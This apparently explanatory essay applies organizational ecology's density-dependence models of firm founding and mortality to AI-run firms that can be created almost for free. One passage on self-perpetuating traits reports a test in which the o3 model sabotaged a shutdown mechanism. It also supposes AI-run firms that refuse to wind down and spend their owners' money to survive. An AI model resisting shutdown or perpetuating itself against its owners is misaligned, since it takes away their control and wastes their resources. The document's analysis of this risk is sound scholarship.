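# Density dependence and founding rates when AI can create firms almost for free

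## Firms as populations, and what almost free founding means

Organizational ecology is a branch of sociology that studies organizations roughly as a biologist studies animals in a habitat, by counting how many of each kind exist, appear and die. It dates from 1977, when the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman asked why there are so many kinds of organizations and used models from population biology to answer. Researchers have since applied the approach to breweries, newspapers, labor unions, credit unions and hotels. The rate at which people found new organizations is central to the theory. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have begun to make parts of founding a firm very cheap.

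### Why count firms instead of following one

In 1977 Hannan and Freeman doubted that changes within existing organizations explain most of the variety among organizations, because established organizations are bad at changing. They accepted that managers sometimes spot a threat, choose a strategy and reorganize, which is the process most writing about business describes. Haveman and David (2008), in *Ecologists and Institutionalists*, list the eight constraints behind Hannan and Freeman's view. The four internal constraints are money already sunk in equipment and specialized staff, the limited information that reaches decision makers, vested interests, and a history that makes some options unthinkable. For example, a research university that is losing students rarely considers giving up teaching. The other four are external. Laws and costs make it hard to enter or leave a market. Information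 about what is happening outside the firm is expensive to get. A firm that changes too much risks losing the acceptance of its customers and of officials. A strategy that would be profitable for one firm may stop being profitable once every rival adopts it.

Singh and Lumsden (1990), in *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology*, state the classical principle that organizations face strong inertia once founded, and that populations of them change largely through births and deaths. Hannan and Freeman (1987), in *The Ecology of Organizational Founding*, a study of American labor unions over 150 years, point out a consequence: if founding stopped, the variety of organizations could only shrink, as one form after another lost out. The founding rate therefore limits how fast organizations can evolve.

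The evidence for inertia is decent, with exceptions. Most studies that Haveman and David review found that change hurt the organizations that attempted it. Young Californian technology firms failed at higher rates after changing their basic model for managing people, but not after hiring a chief executive from outside. Change sometimes helped struggling organizations, and some organizations gained from diversifying after a big shift in the conditions around them.

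All of those organizations were made of people, which makes the theory hard to extend to AI-run firms. An AI-run firm is a business whose day-to-day decisions AI agents make, whoever owns it. It has few employees with vested interests, and its instructions could be replaced overnight. It would still face the external constraints on change, but the internal ones look much weaker. If AI-run firms turn out to be easy to change, adaptation will explain more of what happens to them, and founding and death will explain less.

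Studying populations also has a practical advantage. A researcher can measure deaths by listing the existing firms and following them over time. No such list exists for foundings, because nobody can observe a firm that has not started. Hannan and Freeman considered listing the groups of workers who might have formed unions but gave up. The same woman could be a seamstress, a garment worker, a Socialist and a Yiddish speaker, and organizers at various times recruited on each of those grounds. Inferring the groups from the unions that did form would have been circular. So they treated foundings as arrivals into the population and asked what makes arrivals speed up or slow down. This approach suits AI rather well, since one person with an agent might found no firms or five hundred.

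### The basic terms, with coffee shops

An organizational population is all the organizations of one kind that draw on the same resources, such as the coffee shops in one town. If the town has 100 coffee shops on New Year's Day, the population's density is 100. During the year, 12 shops open and 10 close. The founding rate is 12 a year, and the mortality rate, the chance that an existing shop closes in a given year, is about 10 percent. Turnover is the pace at which shops replace one another, counting both openings and closings.

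A second town also starts the year with 100 shops and ends it with 102, but 60 opened and 58 closed. A count every January would give the same numbers for both towns. But if those rates hold, a shop lasts ten years on average in the first town and less than two in the second. Cheap founding could raise turnover from the first town's level to the second's without changing the density.

Density should affect founding for two reasons. The first is legitimation, the process by which customers, suppliers, investors and officials come to take a kind of organization for granted. It helps the founder of the fifth coffee shop more than the founder of the first. The second is carrying capacity, the number of organizations that the available resources can sustain, which makes it harder to open a hundred-and-fifth shop.

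Density counts each organization once, whatever its size, so a union with 300 members adds as much to it as a union with a million. Hannan and Freeman show that the number of national unions in the United States leveled off about forty years before union membership began to grow rapidly. One of the unions in their data, the International Association of Siderographers, organized the skilled printers of banknotes and stock certificates. It dated from 1899, was still active in 1985 and never had more than 300 members.

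### What gets founded

A founder can create a legal entity, an operating business or a firm with customers, and people often use counts of one type as if they measured another.

A legal entity is a registered company or similar body that can own property, make contracts and face lawsuits. Creating one is easy. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs*, a law article on AI agents, that Wyoming's articles of organization for a limited liability company (LLC) need only a name and the details of a registered agent, who receives the company's legal mail. An operating business turns inputs into goods or services, and it doesn't have to be a legal entity. Many freelancers, for example, never register anything. A firm with customers is one that somebody pays for its goods or services.

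There is a large gap between incorporating a company and having a paying customer. The payments company Stripe runs a service called Atlas, which now incorporates one in five Delaware C corporations, the usual legal form for American startups that want investors. In its review of 2025, 20 percent of Atlas startups had a paying customer within thirty days of incorporating, more than double the share in 2020. The other four in five still had none after a month. Most founders who incorporate through a payments company presumably mean to sell something, so the share with a paying customer is probably lower among all new companies.

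Ecologists had to decide what counts as a founding long before AI. Singh and Lumsden note that some date a founding from formal incorporation and others from when an organization starts taking in inputs and producing outputs, and that most leave out failed attempts to organize. The definition affects the count. Hannan and Freeman traced the histories of 633 unions but counted only 479 foundings, because the rest began as mergers, breakaways or returns to independence. The tailors' union, for example, merged into a larger clothing union in 1914. Most of its members walked out and formed a new union in 1915, which Hannan and Freeman did not count as a founding.

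AI agents widen the gap between the number of registered companies and the number of working businesses. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) announced in May that agents could form companies through Meow, the financial startup he runs. He suggested that every new product, bet or agent could have its own entity and bank account. If someone followed that advice through thirty experiments, a register would show thirty foundings, even if only four experiments led to working products and only one of those earned money.

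Copying makes firms even harder to count. Owners launch AI-run firms from a template, meaning a set of models, instructions, tools and procedures. A copied firm is one launched from the same template as another, or from another firm's current state. Arbel and colleagues observe that AI agents can copy themselves, split, merge and vanish, which makes it hard to say how many agents there are, let alone how many firms. Thirty copies with one owner and shared funds look more like a single firm with thirty branches. A sensible test is whether one copy can run out of money while the others carry on. If it can, the copies are separate members of the population because they can fail separately.

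### What founding costs, and which costs are falling

To start a firm, a founder has to file the paperwork, pass identity checks, open a bank account, develop a product, hire staff, secure starting capital and find customers. Where AI does the work, the founder also needs compute, the processing power that runs the models.

Filing was already cheap. Business Wales' *Companies House fees are changing from 1 February 2026* lists the British digital fees as £100 to incorporate, £50 for the confirmation statement that keeps a company's record current, and £13 to strike it off voluntarily. A company that opens and closes within its first year can pay only £113 in fees. An agent saves the founder the time spent on forms but doesn't reduce the fees.

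Identity checks, meanwhile, have become stricter. Companies House, the UK register, made identity verification compulsory from 18 November 2025 for people who set up or run companies. In the United States, the software vendor Naive sells a tool that lets an AI agent run the process of forming an LLC, which still requires an identity check and a fee payment before anything goes to the filing service. These checks mainly verify the person, however, so someone who has passed one may be able to set up and run a great many companies. Company law has other ways to slow founding, but founders meet the identity check first.

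Until recently, software could not get past the step of opening a bank account. According to the Miami Herald's *AI agents can now open bank accounts and move your money* (2026), banks kept the process slow partly on purpose, to make sure that a person stood behind the money. Meow began letting agents open accounts in April 2026 and added company formation the following month, so one conversation can now produce a company, an account and a card. By default, agents still cannot move money on their own, and transfers are subject to limits and human approval.

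The larger savings are in product and staff, at least for firms that sell software, text or advice. A bakery still needs an oven, a lease and a baker. In *Organizing Intelligence*, a theoretical paper from Google DeepMind, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) build their model on the difference between human expertise, which is in fixed supply, and AI, which a firm can run in as many copies as it will pay the compute for. They add that AI agents are still fairly poor at coordinating with one another, and that the visible result so far is leaner startups, with no big change in employment or market structure.

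Starting capital falls as a result. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025), a study of firm entry after the release of ChatGPT, found more new firms in places more exposed to AI. These firms had fewer shareholders each, and first-time founders accounted for most of the increase. The paper's explanation is that AI takes the place of experience, hired executives and money from partners. Having fewer shareholders fits this explanation, though people also start firms alone for other reasons.

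Customers remain hard to get even when founding a firm is almost free. An AI agent can write a firm's advertisements and answer its emails, but rivals' agents can do the same, and a town does not want more coffee because opening a shop became easier. In the smaller of the two markets Imas and colleagues use as examples, buyers stop paying anything once output reaches a fixed amount, however cheaply firms can produce it.

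AI-run firms have a new cost, compute, which unlike a filing fee continues for as long as the firm operates. Arbel and colleagues base much of their argument on the point that an AI cannot run without compute, so money and compute limit whatever an AI-run firm is trying to do.

Founding is "almost free" only in a narrow sense. Once somebody has a working template and a verified identity, one more firm costs a filing fee plus the compute it uses. The first firm from a template can still be expensive, and so can any firm that needs premises. Cheap copies also need not mean more firms, since an existing company can run the extra copies itself. In the model of Imas and colleagues, better coordination among AIs eventually tips a market toward a few very large firms. They present this as a scenario that follows from their assumptions, not a forecast, but it is a serious alternative to a market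 of millions of tiny companies.

### Traits that keep a firm going

A self-perpetuating trait is a feature that makes an organization more likely to survive or be copied, whether or not it serves owners or customers. A good product can be one, and that isn't a problem. Such traits are troubling when they help an organization survive or be copied without serving owners or customers.

Refusing to wind down is the simplest example of a trait that can become common among surviving firms without anyone designing it. Imagine two AI-run firms, each with $10,000 left and no realistic prospects. One returns the money to its owner and closes. The other spends it on compute and survives another ten months. A survey of the market in month nine would find only the second firm.

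A firm may also spend on its own protection, as when it lobbies for a rule or a subsidy whose main effect is to keep it alive. Older organizations already do something similar. Hannan and Freeman expected established organizations to oppose the creation of new ones as competition tightens, and noted that professional associations often try to restrict entry to crowded fields.

Some templates might carry such traits from the start. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 test by the research group Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the testers changed the instruction to refer to shutting down "the machine" instead of the model, o3 resisted less. Interfering with a shutdown script is very different from refusing to dissolve a company, and a result that depends on the wording is a weak basis for predicting how firms will behave. But the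 test does show that the tendency can arise without anyone asking for it.

Arbel and colleagues are fairly hopeful about selection, which is change in a population because some traits lead to more survival or copying than others. They propose a new kind of company, owned by humans and run by AIs, and expect the badly governed ones to squander their money, run out of compute and "die." The surviving companies would be those that pursue coherent goals and so respond sensibly to the threat of a lawsuit. That may be right, but a company can also coherently pursue its own survival, and this kind of selection does not remove firms that are good at keeping their money.

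Faster turnover could either favor self-perpetuating traits or dilute them. Quick deaths give selection more rounds, and a firm that will not close stands out more when most others are gone within two years. But a flood of newcomers without the trait keeps reducing its share of the population, and when lives are short, luck may decide more of the outcomes than any trait does, an effect biologists call drift. Much depends on where the new firms come from. If founders copy whatever is still running, the trait spreads with every round, but if they start from fresh designs, it lasts only as long as the firms that have it.

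## The density-dependence model of founding and mortality

In the density-dependence model, a population's founding and mortality rates depend on a single number, the population's density. Hannan proposed the model in 1986. Singh and Lumsden trace it to a standard biological model of population growth, in which the death rate rises roughly in a straight line as numbers grow. Hannan added legitimation, so that extra members could help a population before they hurt it. He and Freeman discussed the model at length in their 1989 book *Organizational Ecology*. Hannan and the sociologist Glenn Carroll published the standard mathematical version in *Dynamics of Organizational Populations* in 1992.

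### Why numbers help and then hurt

In *Long-Term Evolutionary Change in Organizational Populations*, Carroll (1996) writes that founders of a new kind of organization face wary investors, must educate suppliers and customers, struggle to find suitable employees, and may encounter hostile rules. Each additional organization makes the kind more familiar, which makes things easier for the next founder. This benefit shrinks as numbers rise. People who already take coffee shops for granted, for example, barely notice another one.

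Hannan and Freeman gave another reason why having more organizations raises the founding rate. Existing organizations are often the only places where people can learn to run one, so a larger population trains more potential founders. This has the same effect on the founding rate as legitimation, so researchers cannot separate the two using only a count of organizations.

Competition in the model is diffuse, meaning that organizations compete by needing the same limited resources, even if they never think of each other as rivals. In Carroll's example, two unions in the same federation may cooperate, but a worker who belongs to one is not available to the other. Carroll argues that competition grows faster as density rises because the number of possible pairs of rivals does. The eleventh coffee shop in a town adds ten new pairs, while the hundred-and-first adds a hundred.

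Kamps and Péli, in *Qualitative Reasoning beyond the Physics Domain*, restate the assumptions of the 1992 book. Legitimation (L) and competition (C) both rise with density (N), legitimation at a decreasing rate and competition at an increasing rate. The founding rate is proportional to L/C and the mortality rate to C/L.

### Building the founding rate

Those assumptions determine the general shape of the curves but not their formula. Hannan and Freeman had already arrived at a formula in their union study by starting with the simplest possible process and changing it where it looked wrong.

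The simplest model of founding is a Poisson process, in which foundings arrive at a constant average rate however many firms already exist. A town would gain about 12 coffee shops a year whether it had five or five hundred. A Yule process, which biologists use for dividing bacteria, makes the rate proportional to N, the number of existing firms, so a town with twice as many shops gets twice as many openings. Hannan and Freeman raised N to a power, a, between 0 and 1, so that each additional shop adds less to the founding rate than the one before. If a is 0.5, going from one shop to two raises the rate by 41 percent, and going from 100 to 101 raises it by half a percent. N^a is the legitimation part of the formula.

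On its own, N^a keeps growing forever. Hannan and Freeman therefore multiplied it by a term that shrinks as the population gets crowded, exp(−bN²). Here exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and b is a small positive number that measures the strength of competition. The square fits the argument about pairs, since the number of pairs among N firms is close to N²/2 when N is large. The whole founding rate, written λ(N), is

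λ(N) = φ · N^a · exp(−bN²)

where φ (phi) stands for everything except density that affects founding. In the union study φ included immigration and the historical period. Hannan and Freeman estimated, for example, that after the two big American union federations merged in 1955, the founding rate at any given density was half what it had been before 1935.

φ can also include competition from a different population. Industrial unions organize everyone at a workplace, while craft unions organize one occupation. Hannan and Freeman's estimates imply that 50 industrial unions cut the founding rate of craft unions by about 70 percent, whereas the number of craft unions had no detectable effect on the founding of industrial unions. They warned that the effect was hard to separate from other changes after 1935. Still, the asymmetry suggests that where AI-run firms and firms run by people want the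 same customers, one group could crowd the other without being crowded in return. φ also includes the cost of founding, and a later section works through what happens when that cost falls sharply.

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a sum, ln λ = ln φ + a ln N − bN², so a researcher can estimate a and b much like the coefficients in an ordinary regression. Hannan and Freeman estimated the rate from the times between successive foundings, since shorter gaps mean a higher rate. They had exact dates for slightly less than half of their 479 foundings and gave the others random dates within the right year. A second set of random dates produced almost the same estimates.

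### Where founding peaks

The logarithm of λ is highest at the same density as λ itself, so it's enough to find where the sum above stops rising. Its slope with respect to N is a/N − 2bN. Setting that to zero gives N² = a/2b, and the founding rate therefore peaks at

N = √(a/2b)

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.00001, then a/2b is 25,000 and the curve peaks at the square root of that, about 158 firms. φ does not appear in this calculation, so it changes the curve's height but not where it peaks.

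For the unions, Hannan and Freeman estimated a at 0.423 and b at 0.000021, so the founding rate peaks at almost exactly 100 unions, where it is about twice the rate at 10. When the population reached its maximum of 211 unions in 1954, density had lowered the founding rate to roughly its level at 20 unions.

The founding rate never reaches zero, however crowded the population gets, so a founding curve of this type can slow growth but cannot stop it. Hannan and Freeman still estimated a rough ceiling of 340 unions from their curve, the point at which the boost from density had disappeared. The actual population stopped growing about a third below that, and they suspected that disbandings and mergers explained the gap. Over the period, 203 unions disbanded and 270 merged or were absorbed.

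### The mortality rate

Legitimation and competition affect mortality in the opposite direction from founding. As a kind of organization becomes accepted, its members find capital, staff and customers more easily, and fewer of them fail. Once the market is crowded, more of them fail. The mortality rate therefore follows a U-shaped curve as density rises.

If mortality were exactly proportional to C/L, with the same L and C as in the founding rate, the bottom of the U would sit at the same density as the founding peak. Researchers estimate the two rates separately, which allows the turning points to differ. They often use a log-quadratic form, so called because the logarithm of the rate is a quadratic in N:

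μ(N) = m · exp(−cN + dN²)

μ (mu) is the mortality rate, and m covers everything that affects it except density. c measures how much legitimation lowers mortality, and d measures how much competition raises it. m, c and d are all positive. The mortality rate is lowest at N = c/(2d). With invented values of m = 0.2, c = 0.01 and d = 0.000025, the rate is about 20 percent a year in a nearly empty market, falls to 7.4 percent at 200 firms and returns to 20 percent at 400.

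### Putting founding and death together

Density rises with foundings and falls with deaths, so its rate of change over time is

dN/dt = λ(N) − μ(N) · N

The mortality rate must be multiplied by N because it is the chance that one firm dies, while λ counts foundings across the whole population. A 5 percent mortality rate means five deaths a year among 100 firms and ten among 200. Kamps and Péli subtract one rate directly from the other. That simplification works for checking the theory's logic, but it would give the wrong number of firms here.

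The following table uses the invented mortality values above and the founding curve with a = 0.5, b = 0.00001 and φ = 2.

| Density | Foundings a year | Mortality rate | Deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.3 | 18.1% | 1.8 |
| 50 | 13.8 | 12.9% | 6.5 |
| 100 | 18.1 | 9.4% | 9.4 |
| 158 | 19.6 | 7.7% | 12.1 |
| 234 | 17.7 | 7.6% | 17.7 |
| 300 | 14.1 | 9.4% | 28.3 |

At 234 firms, foundings equal deaths. Below that density foundings exceed deaths and the population grows, and above it deaths exceed foundings and the population shrinks, so density returns to 234 after a modest shock in either direction. This equilibrium density is the model's carrying capacity. It follows from φ, a, b, m, c and d, and changing any of them changes it.

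The equilibrium lies well past 158 firms, the density at which foundings peak. Growth is fastest at around 110 firms, when foundings are frequent and few firms are dying, and then slows, so density follows an S-shaped curve over time. Even at equilibrium, almost 18 firms enter and as many disappear every year, and the average firm lasts about 13 years.

Kamps and Péli found that the verbal theory needs two unstated assumptions. Legitimation has to rise faster than competition at first, or there would be no early period in which a larger population helps. Competition also has to overtake legitimation eventually, or the population could grow without limit. The founding formula meets both conditions. Near zero, the legitimation term N^a climbs steeply while the competition term exp(bN²) is almost flat, but exp(bN²) eventually outgrows any power of N.

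When density is zero, N^a is zero, so the predicted founding rate is also zero and the model cannot explain the first firm of a new kind. Hannan and Freeman began their observation period in 1836, when the first three national unions appeared, and left open why they appeared then.

### Density delay

The S-curve levels off, but many real populations reach a peak and then shrink. In Carroll's data the number of American car makers fell from almost 350 around 1910 to fewer than 50 in 1945. In 1989 Carroll and Hannan tried to account for such declines by adding density delay, the idea that crowding at the time of founding leaves a lasting mark on a firm. If F is the density when a firm started, its mortality rate becomes

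μ = m · exp(−cN + dN² + sF)

where s is positive if firms that start in crowded times stay weaker. Take an invented s of 0.003 and two firms that face the same market today, one founded when there were 20 firms and the other when there were 200. The later firm's mortality rate is 72 percent higher, and the difference persists even after the market empties out.

This can turn a plateau into a decline. Around the peak, much of the population was founded under crowded conditions. These firms keep dying at high rates after density has begun to fall, so the population can drop below the level where it would otherwise have settled. Numbers may then recover and overshoot again.

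Singh and Lumsden give two reasons why competition at founding might have a lasting effect on a firm. A firm that starts amid intense competition has no resources to spare for building sound routines, so it competes less well at every later age. Newcomers to a crowded market are also pushed to its margins, where they adapt to the poor opportunities and become committed to staying. *Relationship between legitimation, competition and organizational death* (Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes, 2004) reports work by Anand Swaminathan that separates the two effects. He found that scarce resources raise mortality only early on, while a position at the margins raises it permanently, because a firm can improve its abilities more easily than its place in the market.

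Crowding might instead kill the weakest newcomers quickly and leave a tougher group of survivors, which Carroll and Hannan called a "trial by fire." In that case s would be negative. Of the populations that Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes list, only American trade associations and Pennsylvania telephone companies clearly show this pattern.

The difference between the two reasons matters a good deal for AI-run firms. A firm launched from a good template already has its routines, so lacking the resources to build them should hurt it less. But the template doesn't make a better place in the market available.

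Density at founding is a crude measure of the conditions a newcomer faces. A study in the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Innovation and Entrepreneurship Research* refined it with data on motorcycle producers in four countries. The researchers expected newcomers to do better if established firms had to spread their competitive efforts over several waves of entrants. The results supported this prediction in Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States but were conflicting in Australia. Density at founding usually explains only part of the decline in the number of firms after a peak.

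### Mass dependence

Density doesn't account for size, so William Barnett and Terry Amburgey proposed in 1990 adding population mass, the combined size of all the organizations in a population. A simple version adds a term gM to the exponent of the mortality rate, where M is mass and g is the effect of other firms' mass on a firm's mortality. For example, suppose two towns have ten shops each. In the first, every shop has ten employees. In the second, nine shops have ten employees and one has 10,000. Both towns have a density of ten, but mass is 100 in the first and 10,090 in the second. If large rivals take more of the available resources, g should be positive and small shops should die faster in the second town.

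The studies that Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes review disagree about how mass affects mortality. Greater mass went with higher mortality among American breweries but lower mortality among Pennsylvania telephone companies, the population with which Barnett and Amburgey had introduced the idea. Barnett (1997), in *The dynamics of competitive intensity*, offers a possible explanation. An organization can be good at surviving without making survival harder for others, or the reverse. As Carroll summarizes the reasoning, large organizations bundle many activities, some of which could not survive alone, and have ways to stay alive other than outcompeting their rivals. This matters for self-perpetuating traits because it makes long survival poor evidence that an organization is good at its work.

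Mass also helps describe populations in which the number of organizations and their total size change differently, as happened among American unions. Barron (1999), in *The Structuring of Organizational Populations*, combined models of founding, failure and growth to explain both a fall in density and how population mass changed over time. Applying mass dependence to AI-run firms would require a measure of size other than employees, perhaps revenue or spending on compute.

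### Rate dependence

The last addition concerns recent events. Jacques Delacroix and Carroll, studying newspapers in Argentina and Ireland in 1983, found that foundings in one year affected foundings in the next. Would-be founders seem to take a burst of new papers as a sign of opportunity, but a very large burst uses up the resources that the next founders need. Hannan and Freeman put this into the union formula through B, the number of foundings in the previous year:

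λ = φ · N^a · exp(−bN² + gB − hB²)

In this formula, g measures the encouragement and h the exhaustion. They estimated g at 0.117 and h at 0.004. The effect is greatest after a year with about 15 foundings, which raises the rate to 2.3 times what it would be after a year with none. The busiest years, 1897 and 1903, had 19 foundings each. A burst of organizing can therefore lead to more organizing for a while, which may be why union foundings came in waves.

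Firm deaths can affect founding in a similar way. A firm that closes releases staff, equipment and customers that a founder can use, so some deaths encourage founding, but when a great many firms die, potential founders take it as a warning.

The effect on mortality is less clear, because recent foundings and deaths could each raise or lower it. Núñez Nickel and Moyano Fuentes explain that many recent foundings might indicate plentiful resources or saturate the market, and that recent deaths might free resources or indicate a hostile environment.

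Rate dependence is less well supported than density dependence. Singh and Lumsden note some evidence that its effects are weaker when a study includes both. Hannan and Freeman also acknowledged that their result might come from slow changes in conditions they had not measured, since a few good years in a row would raise each year's foundings even if no founders imitated others.

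## How well the model has held up

The founding curve fits the history of American unions well and has since fitted many other populations. The evidence on deaths is weaker, and since 1989 researchers have argued about whether the rising part of the curve has anything to do with acceptance.

### American unions

Hannan and Freeman tried to find every national union that had ever existed in the United States, however briefly. They used ten lists published between 1887 and 1985, along with government reports and labor histories, and their coders added any other union they came across. The old lists were valuable because modern directories leave out unions that collapsed a century ago. The 1836 start date was just as important, because data beginning in 1930 would have missed the years when legitimation should matter most.

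Hannan and Freeman used partial likelihood, which compares the gaps between foundings only by their rank in length, and added terms to the model one at a time. A version in which density could only raise the founding rate gave an exponent, a, of 0.286. Adding the crowding term raised a to 0.554 and improved the fit by 21.9 on a standard test, where chance alone produces more than 3.8 only one time in twenty. Adding the previous year's foundings improved the fit by another 22.7. In the final version, which also accounts for immigration, a is about five times its standard error and b about three and a half times. Every version with a crowding term puts the founding peak between roughly 95 and 100 unions, so the other terms barely affect its position.

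They also checked whether other factors explained the apparent effects of density. Wages, business failures, national income, patents, railroad construction and several other measures had no large or systematic effect once density was in the model, and the density effects remained whichever of these they added. Foundings were somewhat lower in years of heavy immigration and somewhat higher in years when immigration jumped, but the evidence for both was weak.

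In Hannan and Freeman's data, the number of unions grew explosively until 1905 and stayed fairly high afterwards, so all the crowded years come late. Anything that gradually discouraged new unions during the twentieth century would look like an effect of crowding. Hannan and Freeman allowed for sudden shifts in 1935 and 1955, but that doesn't rule out a gradual one.

The other weak point appears when the unions are split by type. Among industrial unions the hump is clear, and the estimates imply that foundings peaked at about 22 unions. Among craft unions, which account for 355 of the foundings, the crowding term is significant at the 5 percent level in only one of four versions. Growth in the number of industrial unions lowered craft foundings more reliably than growth in the number of craft unions did. Some of the crowding in the combined curve may therefore come from competition between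 the two types.

### Deaths, and the size of rivals

In a 1990 review of the field, Singh and Lumsden judged the evidence on foundings strong and the evidence on deaths mixed. In several populations, including California wineries, the model fit foundings but not deaths. One explanation is that the records began too late to cover the early years, when growing numbers should make deaths rarer. But Singh and Lumsden point out that the successful founding results came from the same incomplete records. It is odd that the model fit foundings without data from the early years if those years are essential.

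When Barnett and Amburgey added population mass, the combined size of all firms, to a density model of early telephone companies, the predicted density patterns disappeared. Singh and Lumsden considered the mass explanation one of the most plausible alternatives to the density model. Mass would matter a great deal in a market with three huge AI companies and a million tiny AI-run firms, where the number of firms might be a very poor guide to how hard it is to survive.

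### Carmakers, and how far acceptance spreads

Hannan and Freeman were puzzled that the number of unions seemed to be limited at the national level, since a garment workers' union and a miners' union hardly compete for members. Density could also affect legitimation over a different geographic area than it affects competition. Hannan, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *Organizational Evolution in a Multinational Context* (1995), using carmakers that entered the industry in Belgium, Britain, France, Germany and Italy between 1886 and 1981.

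The ordinary model's predictions held in all five countries when it was fitted to each one separately. In a second version, the number of carmakers in the whole of Europe drives legitimation, while competition comes only from a country's own carmakers. The reasoning is that a Belgian investor could learn from French factories that making cars was a real business, even if those factories sold few cars in Belgium. The data supported this version in the four continental countries but not in Britain.

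Legitimation does not always reach farther than competition, and telephone companies in Iowa show nearly the opposite pattern. Haveman and David describe a study in which distant companies, both commercial firms and nonprofit mutuals, raised a company's risk of failure, and only nearby mutuals lowered it. Perhaps this is because neighboring companies could connect their lines, which would be a local benefit, while familiarity with cars spread more widely.

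If AI-run firms behave like carmakers, with acceptance spreading worldwide while customers stay local, a country could skip the slow start. With the invented values a = 0.5 and b = 0.00001, a country with 10 AI-run firms of its own and 1,000 abroad would gain new ones ten times as fast as an isolated country with 10. Its founding rate would also peak at about 24 domestic firms instead of 158, because one more local firm would add almost nothing to acceptance but still take customers. This applies to firms that serve a local market, such as one that handles bookings for plumbers. A firm that sells software online also competes with firms abroad, so it gets no such head start.

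### Where the effect is strong

*Organizational Form Emergence* (2014), a meta-analysis in the *Journal of Management*, combines the results of separate density studies. Its first stage estimates the average effect of density on legitimation across populations. The average is positive, so the result for unions was not an isolated one, but the effect varies widely between populations.

The second stage looks for features of a population that could explain the variation. The researchers proposed two: how simple the organizations' goals seem to outsiders and how tangible their products are. People should find it easier to accept a new kind of organization when they can see what it is for and handle what it makes. Both features were associated with stronger legitimation, and density raised founding rates more in manufacturing and in for-profit industries.

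AI-run firms fit this pattern only partly. Most would presumably exist to make money, which is a simple goal. But the ones that are cheapest to found sell software, text or advice, and customers can't inspect legal advice the way they can inspect a bicycle. Growth in the number of firms may therefore win less acceptance than it did for carmakers, which means a smaller a in the model. In the example above, with no firms abroad, cutting a from 0.5 to 0.2 would make foundings peak at 100 existing firms instead of 158. Customers may also doubt that the goal is simple if they wonder what the AI is really trying to do.

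This is a loose prediction. Manufacturing and for-profit status are rough proxies for how people see an organization, and they group a hospital chain with a lemonade stand.

### Does a count measure acceptance?

In 1989 the sociologist Lynne Zucker objected that ecologists had never observed legitimacy, only inferred it from the number of organizations. She also suggested that deaths might rise in an old population mainly because people stop accepting that kind of organization, as may have happened to the Dutch fur industry, rather than because of crowding.

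Carroll and Hannan replied to Zucker the same year. They argued that nobody needed to observe legitimacy directly, and that institutionalists like Zucker also inferred it indirectly. Institutionalists explain organizations by the rules, beliefs and expectations around them.

Joel Baum and Walter Powell raised the objection again in 1995, in a comment on the carmaker study. In Haveman and David's account, institutionalists argue that being taken for granted is only one part of an organization's legitimacy. Laws can also permit or obstruct an organization, and experts can endorse or condemn it, and this legal and expert support need not rise and fall with the number of organizations. Institutionalists would measure legitimacy through laws, press coverage, and ties to the state and the professions.

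Kidney dialysis is a good case for the model's critics. In *The Emergence of Organizational Forms*, Ruef (2000) recounts that hospitals offered dialysis in their own departments during the 1960s. Independent dialysis centers appeared only after Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance program, to cover the treatment in 1972. A count of centers before then would have been zero, so the first foundings followed a change in the law rather than a change in density.

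Law had a less visible effect on the unions. The Wagner Act of 1935 gave legal protection to organizing, and labor historians commonly credit it with the spread of industrial unions. Hannan and Freeman found no statistically clear rise in the founding rate of industrial unions over the next twenty years, but their estimate is too imprecise to show whether the act mattered. It is compatible with anything from a fall of more than half to a fivefold increase.

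Disk arrays, sets of disk drives that work together as one storage unit, are harder to explain by counting firms. Many companies began making them, but their growing number did not establish "disk-array producer" as a recognized kind of company. Haveman and David explain that most of the producers came from other industries and kept their main identities there. Only firms that made nothing but disk arrays would have helped establish the category.

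The same could happen to AI-run firms. A bookkeeping service run by agents may present itself as a bookkeeping service, and its customers may never group it with an AI-run travel agency. Ten thousand such firms could then exist without making "AI-run firm" a familiar category.

AI-run firms might not need to win acceptance as a new category. Rossman (2014), in *The Diffusion of the Legitimate and the Diffusion of Legitimacy*, models how people judge something new. They may adopt it without checking what others do if it fits a category they already accept. Otherwise, they watch their peers. An AI-run shop that looks like any other online shop could benefit from the acceptance that online shops already have, and the early stretch of the founding curve, where growing acceptance raises founding rates, would hardly exist. Ruef found something similar in a study of 48 kinds of organization in American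 health care between 1965 and 1994. A new kind was more likely to emerge as the number of organizations with similar identities grew, until crowding made it less likely. The attention that people in the sector gave to those identities also mattered.

Several studies have analyzed firm counts and institutions together, and both tend to matter. Density and rising nationalism together helped explain the founding of Finnish newspapers. Connections to powerful state bodies protected young and small child-care centers from failure. This evidence favors keeping the count in the model and adding measures of law and endorsement.

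Zucker had the better argument about what the count means. A measure isn't good just because its critics also measure something indirectly. Learning can raise foundings too, and Singh and Lumsden note that early growth in the semiconductor industry could reflect firms copying technical skills. The ecologists were right that the curve predicts foundings, and a forecaster can use it without knowing why it rises.

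That defense works less well when founding is almost free. Organizers of a national union had to persuade workers, often in several cities, so each founding was a sign that people accepted the idea. One owner can launch 10,000 copied firms without persuading anybody. If a fair number of those are scams, acceptance could even fall as the number of firms grows.

### Online groups

Online groups are a useful check on the model because starting one costs almost nothing. They depend on their members' time and attention, and a person who spends an evening in one group can't spend it in another. But one group can use know-how without leaving less for the others.

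Researchers who study online groups usually replace the count of groups with overlap density, a measure of how much a group shares its members or topics with other groups. *Identifying Competition and Mutualism Between Online Groups* (TeBlunthuis and Hill, 2021) summarizes four earlier studies with conflicting results. Usenet discussion groups that shared more members with other groups lost participants. Petitions that shared topics with many others also attracted less participation. New wikis on the hosting service Wikia survived longer when their members also belonged to other wikis. Only a study of a company's internal social network found the hump-shaped relationship that the theory predicts.

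TeBlunthuis and Hill ran their own test on Reddit, a site of user-run discussion groups. They took the 10,000 groups with the most comments, leaving out the mainly pornographic ones, and compared each group's overlap with its growth between November 2019 and April 2020. They found the hump, with growth peaking almost exactly at the middle of the overlap range, but it was very low. Typical groups well below or above the middle lost only about one commenter each over 24 weeks.

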